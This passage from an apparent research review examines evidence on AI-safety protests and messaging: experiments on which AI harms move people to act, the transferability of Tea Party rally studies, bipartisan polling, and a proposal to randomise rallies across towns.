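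It would be risky for PauseAI to count on Stop AI's blockades making it look moderate. People have to know that the two groups are different, and their similar names make that harder. Social Change Lab itself suggests that the effect may work best in large movements, where the public can easily tell the factions apart. Public support for the demand may matter too. In a survey of 120 experts on social change cited by Animal Charity Evaluators, 69 percent thought disruptive tactics were effective for issues with high public support, but only 30 percent thought so for issues with low support. Regulating AI polls well, but Stop AI's demand to destroy every model as capable as GPT-4 may not.

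### Experiments on AI messages

No published experiment appears to measure how people react to an AI protest. Social Change Lab wrote in a Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, that "virtually no empirical research exists" on mobilising people around AI governance. Researchers have since tested several messages about AI, but not protests.

In March 2026, the lab ran its own trial in Britain of arguments about AI's harms. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post by a technology founder, gives some of the trial's scores for willingness to act. Environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The scores seem to be relative, so they don't mean that 14 percent of people would act to prevent extinction. By the end of the study, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

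The post argues that actual protests fit this pattern, because about 300 people joined PauseAI's largest march, held in London in February, while 1,800 signed a petition against a data centre in one Pennsylvania town. The comparison is unfair because signing a petition takes far less effort than marching.

The harms that worry people most may also differ from those that make them act. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that the lab also found autonomous weapons to be the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat.

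Trippenbach and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and also found that messages about existential risk were the weakest. Messages about jobs and children did best. In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 American and British participants, reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms, so campaigners who believe extinction is the greatest danger can still talk about it.

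Messages that favour AI can also change opinions. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned messages to a representative sample of 2,142 Americans. Those who read positive messages about AI's environmental effects became less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for adopting AI. Campaigners who focus on data centres' water use should therefore expect companies to respond with claims about how AI helps the environment.

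The consultancy Engagious tested a longer argument on conservative and liberal focus groups, whose members turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. According to *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the argument that worked for both conservatives and liberals began with current problems such as job losses and harm to children, moved on to recent incidents of AI deception and hacking, and ended with catastrophe. This suggests a way to mention catastrophic risk without opening with it. But no comparison group heard the same points in a different order, so the tests can't show that the order mattered.

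### From Tea Party votes to AI laws

The rainfall studies are much better than NAVCO at identifying causes, because movements choose their tactics but don't control the weather. However, the studies measure much smaller changes than the fall of a government, over shorter periods. Madestam and colleagues found a shift of a point or two in an election less than two years after the rallies. A movement could repeatedly achieve shifts of that size without getting a law passed.

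The protests in these studies also concerned issues on which the parties had already taken sides. Voters won over by a Tea Party rally could vote Republican, but voters won over by an AI rally may have no obvious party to choose. The Annenberg Public Policy Center finds that concern about AI is bipartisan. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters in which majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation. Bipartisan support could help a campaign that needs votes from both parties in Congress, but it makes the Tea Party's electoral gains a poor predictor of what an AI rally would achieve.

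Trying to make AI a partisan issue might backfire. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) concluded that politicising AI reduces its potential to mobilise people. They ran a preregistered survey experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy.

The Tea Party result most likely to transfer to AI safety is the growth in local organisation. It comes from an established democracy and doesn't depend on one party adopting the cause. It also concerns rallies of a size that AI groups could conceivably reach, since the average county with a rally had 815 protesters. Madestam and colleagues estimate that every 11 extra protesters in 2009 led to about one extra local organiser the following year. AI groups shouldn't expect the same rate, because the Tea Party had well-funded national organisations ready to sign people up.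 But the result is a reason to judge a rally partly by how many people are still active a year later. In reply to the EA Forum review, an organiser at PauseAI US similarly argued that protests build a movement even when they don't win their immediate demand.

AI groups could test the effect of rallies themselves. A group with 40 suitable towns and enough volunteers for 20 rallies could draw lots to choose which towns hold one, which answers the EA Forum review's question about how anyone could assign protests at random. A year later, the group could compare the number of active members in towns with and without rallies. Forty towns would be far too few to detect a one-point change in an election, but they might be enough to show whether rallies recruit people who stay.
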